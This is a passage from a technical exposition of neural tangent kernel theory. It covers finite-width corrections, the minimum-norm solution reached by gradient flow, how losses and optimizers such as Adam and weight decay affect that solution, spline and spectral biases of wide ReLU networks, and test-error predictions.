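All the limits so far hold the depth fixed while the width grows. At finite width, the kernel varies between random initializations by an amount that depends on both depth and width. In *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Hanin and Nica (2019) found that for fully connected ReLU networks with d layers of width m, the ratio E[Θ(x, x)²] / E[Θ(x, x)]² is exp(5d/m), up to constant factors. A ratio near 1 would mean that the kernel is almost the same for every initialization. If depth and width grow together, the ratio does not approach 1, however many parameters the network has.

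The kernel also moves during training. For one gradient step on a single example, Hanin and Nica show that the average relative change in Θ(x, x), per unit of step size, is of order

(d²/(m n₀)) exp(5d/m)

where n₀ is the number of input coordinates. At fixed depth this falls like 1/m, in agreement with the constant-kernel theorems. If depth, width and input dimension all grow in proportion, it stays at a fixed size, and the kernel can adapt to the data even in a network with unlimited parameters.

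Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, add the variance of the initial weights, σ_w² divided by the width, to the analysis. For ReLU networks, gradients shrink with depth when σ_w² is below 2 (the ordered phase) and grow with depth when it is above 2 (the chaotic phase). The boundary at exactly 2 is the edge of chaos. As depth and width go to infinity with a fixed ratio, the variation of Θ(x, x) vanishes in the ordered phase. In the chaotic phase and at the edge of chaos, it grows exponentially with the depth-to-width ratio.

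Their formula for the chaotic phase also applies at the edge of chaos when the input dimension is small compared with the width. By this formula, the standard deviation of Θ(x, x) is about 19% of its mean when the network is a hundred times as wide as it is deep, about 67% when it is ten times as wide as deep, and more than seven times the mean when depth equals width. Multiplying the output by a constant α doesn't change these ratios, since it scales the mean and the standard deviation alike.

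Corrections for finite width can be calculated if the network isn't too deep. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2025) uses a bookkeeping method from particle physics to calculate the leading corrections to the kernel's statistics. The results match sampled networks from a width of about 20 upwards. But the linear theorems need a fixed kernel, and the corrected kernel still varies between random initializations and changes during training. For networks whose depth is comparable to their width, Seleznova and Kutyniok conclude that the kernel can stay approximately constant during training only in the ordered phase, where the gradients reaching the lower layers shrink as the network gets deeper.

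## Carrying the minimum-norm result over to regression

A wide network in the kernel regime stays close to its linearized model throughout training, so the least-squares result for linear models also describes the solution the network reaches. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019) proved this in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*. They showed that gradient flow converges to the parameters closest to their initial values θ₀ among all those that make the linearized model fit the training data. Equivalently, it converges to the function closest to the initial output f₀ among all functions that fit the data, with distance measured in the RKHS norm of the tangent kernel.

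Write Θ for the matrix of kernel values between the training inputs and Θ(x, X) for the row of kernel values between x and those inputs. The limit is then

f∞(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

This is kernel regression on the part of the targets that the initial network gets wrong, added to the initial output.

### The proof

The theorem covers any differentiable loss that is zero when the outputs equal the targets and has a positive value and nonzero gradient otherwise. It also assumes that the tangent features ∇f(xᵢ, θ₀) of the training examples are linearly independent, which makes Θ invertible.

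1. Training slows to a halt. Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the parameters. The loss cannot fall below zero, so the squared speed, summed over all time, is at most the initial loss, and the speed tends to zero.
2. It halts at a fit. The velocity of the parameters is a combination of the tangent features, and the coefficients are the slopes of the loss with respect to the outputs. Since the features are independent, the velocity can vanish only if every slope vanishes, and that happens only when the outputs equal the targets.
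3. The parameters never leave θ₀ plus the span of the tangent features, because every velocity lies in that span.
4. By the same Pythagoras argument as in linear regression, exactly one fitting solution lies there, and it is the one closest to θ₀.
5. The RKHS norm of a change in the function is the length of the shortest parameter change that produces it. If some other fitting function were closer to f₀ in this norm, its shortest parameter change would also fit the data and would be shorter than the one from step 4, which is impossible.

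Step 2 needs some care with losses that flatten out far from the target, because the slopes could vanish while the errors grow without bound. Convex losses, including every power of the error above the first, don't have this problem. *Make the most of what you have* (2025), a thesis on matrix computations, groups the solution formula with the representer theorems, in which the best function in an infinite-dimensional space is a finite combination of kernel functions.

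The five steps apply to the linearized model. For the squared loss, the bound from the previous section extends them to the network itself, with an error of order 1/√m at width m. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proves directly that a sufficiently wide, fully trained ReLU network agrees with tangent-kernel regression on any given test input. The paper's kernel regression formula assumes zero initial output.

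Without the linearization, gradient flow need not end at the fitting parameters closest to its start. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues, 2026) uses the model f(x) = θ₁θ₂x with the single example x = 1, y = 1. From the start (2, 0), gradient flow keeps θ₁² − θ₂² constant and ends at about (2.06, 0.49). The fitting point closest to the start is about (2.11, 0.47), and the linearized model ends at (2, 0.5). From (20, 0), the three points agree to within 0.0002 because the parameters move only about 0.05.

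### Why the choice of loss does not matter

The proof uses the loss only through its slopes, so changing the loss changes the path but not the span or the set of fitting solutions. These meet at one point, so every loss in the class leads there. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues had already made this argument for linear models in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018). Their argument covers all losses with what they call a unique finite root, such as the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones.

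Take two training points whose kernel matrix is

Θ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

with targets (1, 0), and a test point whose kernel values with the training points are (1, 1). The initial output is zero everywhere. Solving Θα = y gives α = (2/3, −1/3), so the limit at the test point is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

With the squared loss, the second training output first rises above its target of 0, because the kernel couples it to the first output. It peaks at about 0.19, when the first output is 0.62, and then returns to 0. With the fourth power of the error, it peaks at about 0.28, when the first output is 0.65. Both runs end with outputs of (1, 0) on the training points and 1/3 on the test point.

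With the fourth-power loss, the gradients become tiny near the target, so the errors eventually shrink only like 1/√t, whereas with the squared loss they shrink exponentially. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest using a power above 2 early in training, when errors are large, and a power between 1 and 2 near the end.

They also trained an actual network with two hidden layers of 500 ReLU units on four points of the curve sin(4x), once with the squared loss and once with the fourth-power loss, from the same initial weights. The two trained functions overlapped at the training points and at all 500 test inputs. This is a small test, and the large initial weights favour the kernel regime. The theory for finite networks is also weaker here, since the bounds from the previous section do not cover every loss in the class.

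Cross-entropy is outside the class altogether, since no finite output minimizes it, and the section on classification takes it up.

### The whole path under the squared loss

With half the squared error as the loss, one can write down the output at every moment and not only at the end. Lee and colleagues give the solution for gradient flow with step size η, which here just sets the speed:

f_t(X) − y = e^(−ηΘt) (f₀(X) − y)

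f_t(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηΘt)) (y − f₀(X))

where I is the identity matrix. Nobody has to run gradient descent to evaluate these formulas, which need only the kernel and the initial outputs.

The error along each eigenvector of Θ shrinks by the factor e^(−ηλt), where λ is the eigenvalue. In the example, the eigenvectors are (1, 1) with eigenvalue 3 and (1, −1) with eigenvalue 1. The targets split equally between them:

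(1, 0) = ½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1)

So training fits the average of the two targets three times as fast as their difference. At ηt = 1, the fraction of the initial error that remains is e^(−3), or about 5%, along (1, 1) and e^(−1), or about 37%, along (1, −1).

| ηt | First training output (target 1) | Second training output (target 0) | Test output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
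| 1 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

The test point is equally similar to both training points, so its output depends only on the sum of the two training outputs. At ηt = 1, the test output has moved 95% of the way to its final value, while the first training output is still 0.21 short of its target. How quickly a prediction converges depends on which eigenvectors contribute to it, and the training loss is a poor guide to that.

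For gradient descent with finite steps, the factor after k steps is (1 − ηλ)^k. Ten steps of size 0.1 give outputs of about (0.81, 0.16), close to the values at ηt = 1 in the table.

Training learns the components with small eigenvalues last, so a model stopped early has learned little of them. A ridge penalty has a similar effect. If one adds ½μ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss and trains to the minimum, the model learns a fraction λ/(λ + μ) of each component, whereas gradient flow stopped at time t has learned 1 − e^(−ηλt). With μ = 1/(ηt), the two fractions nearly agree for small eigenvalues, and both approach 1 for large ones. They differ more in between. At ηt = 1 the example has learned 95% and 63% of its two components, while ridge with μ = 1 learns 75% and 50%. Early stopping therefore also acts as a regularizer, but it shrinks the components with larger eigenvalues somewhat less than ridge does.

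Both methods suppress the components that add the most to the RKHS norm for their length. A component of squared length c² along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ adds c²/λ to the squared norm. Here both components of the targets have the same length, but the difference adds 1/2 to the squared norm and the average adds only 1/6, for a total of 2/3. If the targets contain noise, a fit that reproduces the noise along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues therefore has a large norm, and stopping before training fits those directions can improve predictions. Stopping too soon also discards real signal in those directions.

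The penalty in this comparison is on the distance from θ₀, not on the size of the parameters. Whittle and colleagues point out that gradient flow in the kernel regime converges to exactly the solution obtained as the penalty coefficient shrinks to zero.

### The error from a random initial output

The limit contains f₀, the untrained network's random output. Under the 1/√m scaling, f₀ does not shrink as the network widens. Training replaces it with the targets at the training points, but part of it remains elsewhere.

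Suppose that in the example the initial output is (0, 1) on the training points and 0 at the test point. Training has to change the training outputs by (1, −1), and the effects of these two changes cancel at the test point, so the prediction there stays at 0. With a zero initial output, the prediction was 1/3. With an initial output of (0, −1) on the training points, which is just as likely as (0, 1) under a symmetric random initialization, and 0 at the test point, the prediction is 2/3.

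Because kernel regression is linear in the targets, Zhang and colleagues could separate this effect exactly:

f∞ = (fit to y from zero) + f₀ − (fit to f₀ from zero)

The last two terms are the error that would remain if the same model, starting from zero, were trained on the values of f₀ at the training points. In the example they come to 0 − 1/3. Their sum is zero at the training points and largest for the parts of f₀ that those points poorly determine, mainly its rapid oscillations.

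The squared error, averaged over random initializations, is therefore the error of the model that starts from zero plus the average error of learning f₀. The cross term averages to zero because f₀ does, and so does any linear function of it. A random initial output therefore never lowers the expected error, unless its distribution carries information about the target. The extra error shrinks with more training data.

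Averaging the predictions of many independently initialized networks also removes the extra term, since the limit's mean over initializations is the fit from zero. Lee and colleagues calculate the spread around that mean. They show that this spread is not, in general, a Bayesian measure of uncertainty, because it does not correspond to the posterior of any probabilistic model. It does correspond to one if training adjusts only the last layer.

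Training a large ensemble is expensive, and starting from very small weights is no cure, because the kernel shrinks along with the output and the network may leave the kernel regime. Zhang and colleagues propose the antisymmetric initialization instead. One makes two copies of the network with identical initial parameters θ₀ and trains

g(x) = (f(x, θ) − f(x, θ′)) / √2

with θ and θ′ as separate parameters. The copies cancel at the start, so g is zero for every input. Each copy contributes half of the original kernel, because its gradient carries a factor of ±1/√2 that gets squared, so the kernel of g equals that of f. The price is twice as many parameters.

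An earlier method, the doubling trick, duplicates only the units of the last hidden layer and gives the duplicates opposite output weights, as Zhu does in a network with a single hidden layer. In a deep network, a change in an earlier layer affects both duplicates equally, so its effects cancel at the output. Zhang and colleagues prove that the kernel contributions of the earlier layers vanish and those of the last two layers double.

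On ten points of the sine curve, with two hidden layers of 5,000 units, the decomposition accurately predicted the function the ordinary network learned. The antisymmetric network produced a flatter interpolation and trained much faster. A network of the same doubled size with a fully random start was also slow, so the extra parameters did not cause the speedup. On the Boston house price data, with 400 training examples and 100,000 hidden units, the decomposition again matched the trained network, and the antisymmetric start gave a much smaller test error.

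In these two experiments the initial weights were five to ten times larger than a common default rule gives. Larger weights make f₀ larger, which increases the benefit of removing it, so the gain should be smaller at ordinary scales. Zhang and colleagues also report faster training and better accuracy for a network with four hidden layers of 400 units, trained on handwritten digits with cross-entropy and the Adam optimizer. None of the theorems apply to that setting.

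### Optimizers that stay in the span

The proof relies on each update being a linear combination of the tangent features, which is also true for several variants of gradient descent. A step of stochastic gradient descent combines the features of the examples in its batch. Momentum adds up earlier steps, which already lie in the span of the features. Gunasekar and colleagues prove the result for momentum when the weights start at zero, as the linearized model's weights, θ − θ₀, always do. If training converges to an exact fit, the limit therefore doesn't depend on step size, batch size or momentum.

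Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2026), in *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime*, also cover two common modifications of gradient descent for linear models. Gradient clipping shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length, and normalization divides each gradient by roughly its own length. Both change how far a step goes but not its direction, and for small enough steps both converge to the solution closest to the starting point among those that fit the data, even with random batches.

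### Adam

Adam divides each parameter's averaged gradient by the typical recent size of that parameter's gradient. This changes the direction of the step, which then generally lies outside the span.

The two-weight example from the first section shows how. The feature vector is (1, 2) and the target is 1, so every gradient is a multiple of (1, 2), and gradient descent moves from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.4). If we ignore the small constant ε in its divisor, Adam divides out the factor of 2 between the components, so its steps point along (1, 1) and it ends at (1/3, 1/3). With the feature map (x², 2x), gradient descent learns the curve 0.2x² + 0.8x and Adam learns (x² + 2x)/3. Both curves pass through the training point, but at x = 2 they give 2.4 and 2.67. Adam's solution also has the larger squared RKHS norm, 0.222 against 0.2. Smaller steps don't bring the two solutions closer together.

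If the rescaling were the same throughout training, the theory would survive with a different kernel. Multiplying the steps of parameter k by a fixed factor dₖ gives the kernel

Σₖ dₖ ∂ₖf(x) ∂ₖf(z)

where ∂ₖ is the derivative with respect to parameter k, and training finds the minimum-norm solution for that kernel. Adam's factors depend on the gradients it has met so far. With several training examples, the ratios between the components of the gradient change along the way, and no single kernel describes the whole run.

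Adam resembles steepest descent under the norm that measures the largest component, and the point (1/3, 1/3) is the fitting solution with the smallest such norm. This does not show that Adam minimizes that norm in general, because Gunasekar and colleagues found that steepest descent under a norm need not find the fitting solution with the smallest such norm. In their example with three weights, two training examples and a non-Euclidean norm, the limit depended on the step size, and even with infinitely small steps it was not the minimum-norm solution. For AdaGrad, an older relative of Adam, they expected that no description of the limit under squared loss would be independent of the step size.

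Ghane and colleagues confirm this dependence for a simplified Adam without momentum, which divides each component g of the gradient by ε + |g|. While gradients are large, each step depends almost only on their signs, and once they are small the method behaves like gradient descent. The step size affects when this switch happens, and so affects the limit. They calculated a similar case by hand, using a rule that also treats large and small components differently. With features (1, 2), target 0 and start (1, 1), a step size of 0.1 leads to (0.44, −0.22) and a step size of 0.12 to (0.448, −0.224), while gradient descent leads to (0.4, −0.2) with either. They bound the distance between the limits of their simplified Adam and gradient descent by a constant times the distance from the start to gradient descent's limit. The two methods therefore end close together when training starts close to a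 solution, as in fine-tuning.

The cause is that each parameter has its own step size, not that the step sizes are adaptive. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves that if all parameters share one adaptive step size, the continuous-time method follows the same path as gradient flow at a different speed. His experiments use a model outside the kernel regime, a product of two matrices trained to recover a hidden low-rank matrix from too few measurements. Adam's relative error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 at five learning rates spanning a factor of 100. Moving gradually from separate step sizes to a shared one reduced the error from 0.57 to 0.20.

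Tangent-kernel theory can still be applied to networks trained with Adam. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) shows that every adaptive optimizer has a kernel limit at infinite width, in which an equation for the outputs alone describes training, but that equation is no longer linear. *Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024) constructs a tangent kernel for a modified Adam, which replaces the running average of squared gradients with its expected value over the random initialization. But these limits lack the simple description of the end point of training as the fitting function with the smallest norm.

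Whether Adam's solution is worse depends on the problem. Zhao notes that on some learning problems, adaptive methods fit the training data but do worse than stochastic gradient descent on new data. According to *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025), Adam's bias can help recover a sparse solution, one with few nonzero weights, but can hurt in other settings. In classification, its bias changes even with the batch size (*Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, 2025) and the learning-rate schedule (*Watch Your Step*, 2026).

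### Weight decay

Practical training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step. For stochastic gradient descent, this is equivalent to penalizing ‖θ‖², the squared distance from zero, rather than the squared distance from θ₀. Whittle and colleagues show that the difference matters even when the penalty is vanishingly small, unless θ₀ is zero. In the two-weight example, gradient descent from (0, 1) ends at (−0.2, 0.6). With a tiny amount of decay, the weights first reach that point and then drift along the line of fitting solutions to (0.2, 0.4). The training loss barely changes during the drift, but the prediction on the input (2, 1) moves from 0.2 to 0.8. In a wide network, the initial parameter vector is much longer than the distance the parameters must move to fit the data, so a long enough drift would also take the network out of the region where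 its linearization is accurate.

AdamW applies weight decay separately from Adam's rescaled step. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) suggests that AdamW minimizes the loss subject to a cap of 1/λ on the absolute value of every parameter, where λ is the decay coefficient, but it does not prove that AdamW converges. For λ = 0.01 the cap is 100, and an overparametrized network will typically have many solutions below the cap that fit the training data, so the cap gives almost no information about which of them AdamW reaches.

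## What kind of function the kernel bias prefers

For networks with a single input, a small RKHS norm for the tangent kernel means roughly that the function bends little, and the trained function resembles a spline. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, a small norm means that the function consists mostly of low frequencies.

### Breakpoints and curvature

A ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer is piecewise linear. Each unit a·max(0, wx + b) has a breakpoint at x = −b/w, where it changes the slope of the output by a|w|. In a very wide network, the breakpoints lie so close together that these small slope changes add up to a smooth curve.

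Suppose gradient descent trains only the output weights a. It then fits the data with the smallest sum of squared changes in those weights. If the function has to change its slope by 1 near some x, and 100 units with |w| = 1 have their breakpoints there, each output weight moves by 0.01 and the sum of squares is 0.01. If only 25 units have breakpoints there, each weight moves by 0.04 and the sum is 0.04. The same curvature therefore requires a smaller sum of squares where breakpoints are dense, and doubling the curvature quadruples the sum.

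Jin and Montúfar turn this into a theorem. At width m, the trained network is within order 1/√m of the function g that fits the data and minimizes

∫ (g″(x) − f₀″(x))² / ζ(x) dx

over the range of the data, where f₀ is the initial output. The weight ζ(x) is the density of breakpoints at x multiplied by the average squared input weight of the units that break there.

The random initialization fixes ζ. If input weights and biases are independent Gaussians with standard deviations σ_w and σ_b, then

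ζ(x) = 2σ_w³σ_b³ / (π(σ_b² + σ_w²x²)²)

When the initial weights and biases both have standard deviation 1, the penalty on curvature is 4 times as large at x = 1 as at zero, and 25 times as large at x = 2. If the variance of the biases is 0.1 instead, the penalty at x = 1 is 121 times as large as at zero, so the trained function bends mostly near zero.

If weights and biases are drawn from uniform distributions on (−a_w, a_w) and (−a_b, a_b), ζ is constant for |x| up to a_b/a_w. When the data lie in that range and f₀ is zero, the minimizer is the natural cubic spline, which has no curvature at its two ends. With equal ranges for weights and biases, ζ is constant only between −1 and 1 and falls as 1/x⁴ beyond.

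Take the four points (−1.5, 1), (−0.5, 0), (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 1). Their natural cubic spline comes down from the left with a slope of −1.2, flattens gradually, dips to −0.15 at x = 0 and rises symmetrically on the right. One can write it as

0.1(|x + 1.5|³ − |x + 0.5|³ − |x − 0.5|³ + |x − 1.5|³) − 0.8

With several inputs, the theorem replaces the second derivative with a more complicated measure of curvature across hyperplanes. Suppose the input weights are uniform on the unit sphere and the biases are uniform on an interval that extends at least as far on each side of zero as the length of the longest input. Then the change in the function is a polyharmonic spline, Σ λⱼ‖x − xⱼ‖³ plus a linear function, with Σ λⱼ = 0 and Σ λⱼxⱼ = 0. With one input, it reduces to the formula above. The number of coefficients grows with the number of examples, regardless of how many parameters the network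 has.

### Straight lines are not free

The theorem requires full-batch gradient descent with a small enough step size, and the data must be adjusted. The second derivative of a straight line is zero, so adding a line to the function doesn't change the integral. But a ReLU network has to change its weights to build a line out of its units. Jin and Montúfar's proof adds a free line ux + v to the network, so the theorem holds for targets after a particular line has been subtracted. They suggest estimating that line by linear regression. When they added 10x + 10 to the targets and made no adjustment, the gap between the network and the spline stopped shrinking at a width of about 1,280.

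Liang and Montúfar (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow for Shallow Neural Networks in Univariate Regression*, remove the adjustment by calculating the exact penalty. For input weights of ±1 and breakpoints with a symmetric density p, the change h in the function minimizes the sum of

- ∫ h″(x)²/p(x) dx,
- (h′(−∞) + h′(+∞))², and
- (∫ h″(x)|x| dx − 2h(0))² / E[b²], where E[b²] is the average squared bias.

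The second term favours opposite slopes at the two ends, and the third penalises height. Suppose the biases are uniform on (−2, 2), the initial output is zero and the only training example is x = 0 with target 1. A flat line at height 1 then has a penalty of 3, all from the third term. The function that fits the example with the smallest penalty, 1.5, equals 1 at x = 0, about 1.03 at ±1 and 1.25 at ±2. With target −1, the best function is the same curve upside down.

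Their experiments show this effect by training a network with 4,860 hidden units on copies of one dataset shifted up or down. Data above the axis gave U-shaped functions, data below it gave inverted ones, and only one position gave the natural cubic spline. The common summary that wide ReLU networks learn cubic splines is therefore right about the penalty on squared curvature but wrong about the ends of the curve. With the activation |x| instead of the ReLU, the two extra terms disappear.

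The same paper finds that mirror flow, the small-step limit of mirror descent, reaches the same function as gradient flow for a broad class of potentials, because each weight moves so little that only the potential's curvature at the starting point matters. This no longer holds if one scales the potential up with the width. The weights then move even less, but the penalty on h″ takes on the shape of the potential and need not be quadratic.

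### Which layer does the learning

The spline results depend on using one step size for all parameters. Jin and Montúfar use the standard parametrization, with no prefactor, output weights of typical size 1/√m and input weights of typical size 1. The derivative of the output is then of order 1/√m with respect to an input weight and of order 1 with respect to an output weight. With equal step sizes, the input layer therefore contributes only about 1/m of the kernel. This lets them hold the input layer fixed in the proof, which introduces an error of order 1/m in the linearized model. In their experiment the error was smaller, about m^(−3/2).

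If the factor 1/√m stands outside the trainable weights, as in the original tangent-kernel papers, both layers have derivatives of the same order, and this reduction fails. The input layer then contributes step features, because changing a unit's bias changes the output by a constant on one side of the breakpoint and not at all on the other. Steps let a function bend sharply with little penalty, and the dominant penalty is on its squared slope. The function with the smallest total squared slope through given points connects them with straight lines.

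In *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on ℝ*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2023) consider two-layer ReLU networks with both layers training. They prove that for n equally spaced inputs between 0 and 1, a sufficiently wide network trained for long enough differs from straight-line interpolation by at most a constant times √(log n)/(n − 1)². The same architecture can thus approach a cubic spline or straight-line interpolation, depending on the relative step sizes of its layers.

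### Absolute instead of squared curvature

Straight-line interpolation also arises outside the kernel regime, for a different reason. In *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) ask which function through the data can be represented with the smallest penalty, defined as half the sum of the squared weights, excluding biases. A unit with weights a and w changes the slope by |aw| and adds at least |aw| to the penalty, because ½(a² + w²) ≥ |aw|, with equality when |a| = |w|. The smallest penalty for a slope change of 1 is therefore 1, whether one unit makes the change or a hundred units share it. In the kernel regime, sharing the change among a hundred units divides the penalty by a hundred.

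The penalty on a whole function is the larger of its total absolute curvature, ∫ |f″(x)| dx, and |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|. Straight-line interpolation always achieves the minimum, but other functions often do too. For the four points from before, the slopes between neighbours are −1, 0 and 1, so the slope has to change by at least 2 in total, and the total is the same wherever in the middle the change happens.

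| Function through the four points | Value at x = 0 | Absolute curvature | Squared curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line interpolation | 0 | 2 | infinite |
| Straight sides, parabola in the middle | −0.25 | 2 | 4 |
| V with its tip at x = 0 | −0.5 | 2 | infinite |
| Natural cubic spline | −0.15 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The smooth spline is the only minimizer of the squared penalty, while the other three functions and everything in between all minimize the absolute penalty. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on ten points with a very small weight penalty. The two networks learned visibly different functions, both with the minimum cost of 4.35.

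Jin and Montúfar point out that this result does not describe unpenalized training in the kernel regime, which minimizes the weights' distance from their initial values, not from zero. The absolute penalty also cannot be an RKHS norm, because an RKHS norm comes from an inner product. Regularizing the input weights also changes the features. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) extends the absolute penalty to functions of many inputs, using the same transform as Jin and Montúfar but with absolute values in place of squares.

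### Frequencies on a circle and a sphere

For many inputs, it is often easier to describe the kernel by its eigenfunctions. For a kernel K and a distribution of inputs, an eigenfunction φ with eigenvalue λ satisfies

∫ K(x, z) φ(z) dρ(z) = λ φ(x)

where ρ is the distribution. Eigenfunctions correspond to the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix when there are very many examples. Here too, components with small eigenvalues add the most to the RKHS norm for their size.

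When the inputs are uniform on a sphere and the initial weights have no preferred direction, the kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs. Its eigenfunctions are then the spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart of sine and cosine waves. On a circle they are those waves, and the frequency k is the number of oscillations around the circle.

Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, work out the eigenvalues for two-layer ReLU networks without biases. If both layers train, the kernel between two points of the unit circle at angle θ is

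K = (1/π)(2(π − θ) cos θ + sin θ)

If only the output layer trains, the factor 2 disappears. Integrating these formulas against cos kθ gives the eigenvalues in the table.

| Frequency k | Both layers train | Only the output layer trains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.0171 | 0.0018 |
| 8 | 0.0034 | 0.00010 |
| 3, 5, 7, … | 0 | 0 |

With dense, uniform data, these eigenvalues are the rates at which gradient flow learns the components. The component with frequency 8 therefore takes about 46 times as long to learn as the one with frequency 2 when both layers train, and about 440 times as long when only the output layer trains. This preference for low frequencies is called spectral bias. Bowman and Montúfar credit Ronen and colleagues, among others, with observing it in experiments, and Cao and colleagues with proving it for the training errors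 of very wide ReLU networks.

In d dimensions the eigenvalues fall like k^(−d) if both layers train and like k^(−d−2) if only the output layer does. Bietti and Mairal describe this as a trade-off between smoothness and expressive power. When only the output layer trains, a function of norm 1 can differ by at most 0.01 between two unit-length inputs that are 0.01 apart. When both layers train, their bound is 0.12, and some functions of norm 1 are arbitrarily steep in places.

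Because of the zeros at odd frequencies, a network without biases cannot learn those components in the kernel regime, however much data it has. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) shows that a bias term removes the zeros at any depth, and that the eigenvalues then fall no faster than k^(−d). Greater depth does not change the space of functions, though it can change the sizes of individual eigenvalues. According to *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS* (2020), the deep ReLU kernel on the sphere has the same function space as the Laplace kernel, e^(−c‖x − z‖), a classical kernel with no layers.

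### Test error with n examples

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan used methods from statistical physics to predict the test error of kernel regression from its eigenvalues, and Simon and colleagues later gave a simpler derivation. For regression without a penalty, one first finds the number τ for which

Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + τ) = n

The sum runs over all eigenfunctions. On average, kernel regression then learns the fraction Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + τ) of component i, exactly as ridge regression does with penalty τ. For a target with coefficients cᵢ and label noise of variance σ², the predicted test error on noisy labels is

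n/(n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²) × (Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² cᵢ² + σ²)

For inputs on the circle, with both layers trained, ten examples give τ ≈ 0.0087. The model then learns about 98% of a component with frequency 1, 95% at frequency 2, 66% at frequency 4 and 28% at frequency 8. With forty examples, it learns about 98% at frequency 4 and 91% at frequency 8.

The fractions always add up to n, which limits what a kernel can learn when the input has many dimensions. With 100 dimensions there are 100 independent harmonics of degree 1, 5,049 of degree 2 and 171,600 of degree 3. With ten thousand examples, a kernel can learn nearly all of degrees 1 and 2, but then at most about 3% of each harmonic of degree 3. Networks that learn features sometimes need far fewer examples, as a later section explains.

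Noise is a problem in low dimensions. For eigenvalues that fall like 1/k², the factor in front of the formula tends to 2 as n grows, so fitting the noise adds an error of about σ² that more data does not remove. The formula is only approximate here, because it treats the eigenfunctions like independent random features. For comparison, the network of Lai and colleagues nearly connects the points with straight lines, and the average variance of the interpolated noise between two points is ⅔σ², also for any n. Lai and colleagues prove that the error of the fully trained network stays above a positive constant, whereas a network stopped at the right time has an error of order n^(−2/3), the best possible rate for targets with bounded RKHS norm. *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly* (2023) extends the negative result to wide two-layer networks on spheres of any fixed dimension.

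These results seem to contradict the many experiments in which networks fit their training data and still predict well. Lai and colleagues suggest that classification experiments often stop when every label is correct, long before the loss is close to zero. Their tests with randomly corrupted labels fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, the best stopping time and the time when training accuracy became perfect were further apart when more labels were corrupted.

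The kind of function the kernel bias prefers also depends on the input dimension. *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Zhong, 2020) studies the linearized model of a two-layer network with m units, d inputs and n training examples, when both d and n are large. Once md is much larger than n, the model's test error is close to that of kernel ridge regression, which is close to that of ridge regression on polynomials. The high-degree part of the activation acts as an extra ridge penalty. The model can fit the noise with many small high-degree components, each of which has little effect on predictions at new inputs.

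### Networks too small to fit the data

So far the network has had enough parameters to fit every example. Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Implicit Bias of MSE Gradient Optimization in Underparameterized Neural Networks*, prove that the spectral bias also holds when there are more examples than parameters. In that case there is generally no exact fit, and the bias is the order in which the network learns the components of its target.

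Like the proof by Lee and colleagues, this proof compares the real network with a fixed-kernel model, but one eigenfunction at a time. Along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ, the accumulated discrepancy is at most roughly the size of the difference between the network's kernel and the fixed one, divided by λ. Components with large eigenvalues therefore follow the fixed-kernel prediction even when the kernel changes too much for those with small eigenvalues to do so.

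The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, smooth activations and noiseless targets. Up to logarithmic factors, a width above d/(ελ⁴) and more than p/(ελ⁴) examples, where p is the number of parameters, are enough to learn all components with eigenvalues of at least λ to within a squared error of ε. The sufficient width depends on how complicated the target is, not on the number of examples. The guarantee is weak for high frequencies, since the sufficient width is 10,000 times larger for a component with a tenth of the eigenvalue.

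### Shortcut features

The kernel's eigenfunctions depend on the distribution of the data, and real data are rarely spread evenly over a sphere. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses this dependence to explain shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, 95% of the training images of waterbirds have a watery background, so a network can classify most of them by the background alone.

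One analysis of shortcut learning uses linear networks, whose tangent kernel is proportional to x·z for inputs x and z, and data from a mixture of Gaussian clusters. Cluster k has a share πₖ of the data, mean μₖ and variance σₖ² in every direction. If the means are orthogonal, each direction μₖ gives an eigenfunction with eigenvalue Σᵢ πᵢσᵢ² + πₖ‖μₖ‖². Examples with the shortcut form the large clusters, whose larger πₖ raises the eigenvalue, so the network learns their directions first.

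Their second result concerns the end of training. The weight on direction k has the size

πₖ‖μₖ‖ / (Σᵢ πᵢσᵢ² + πₖ‖μₖ‖²)

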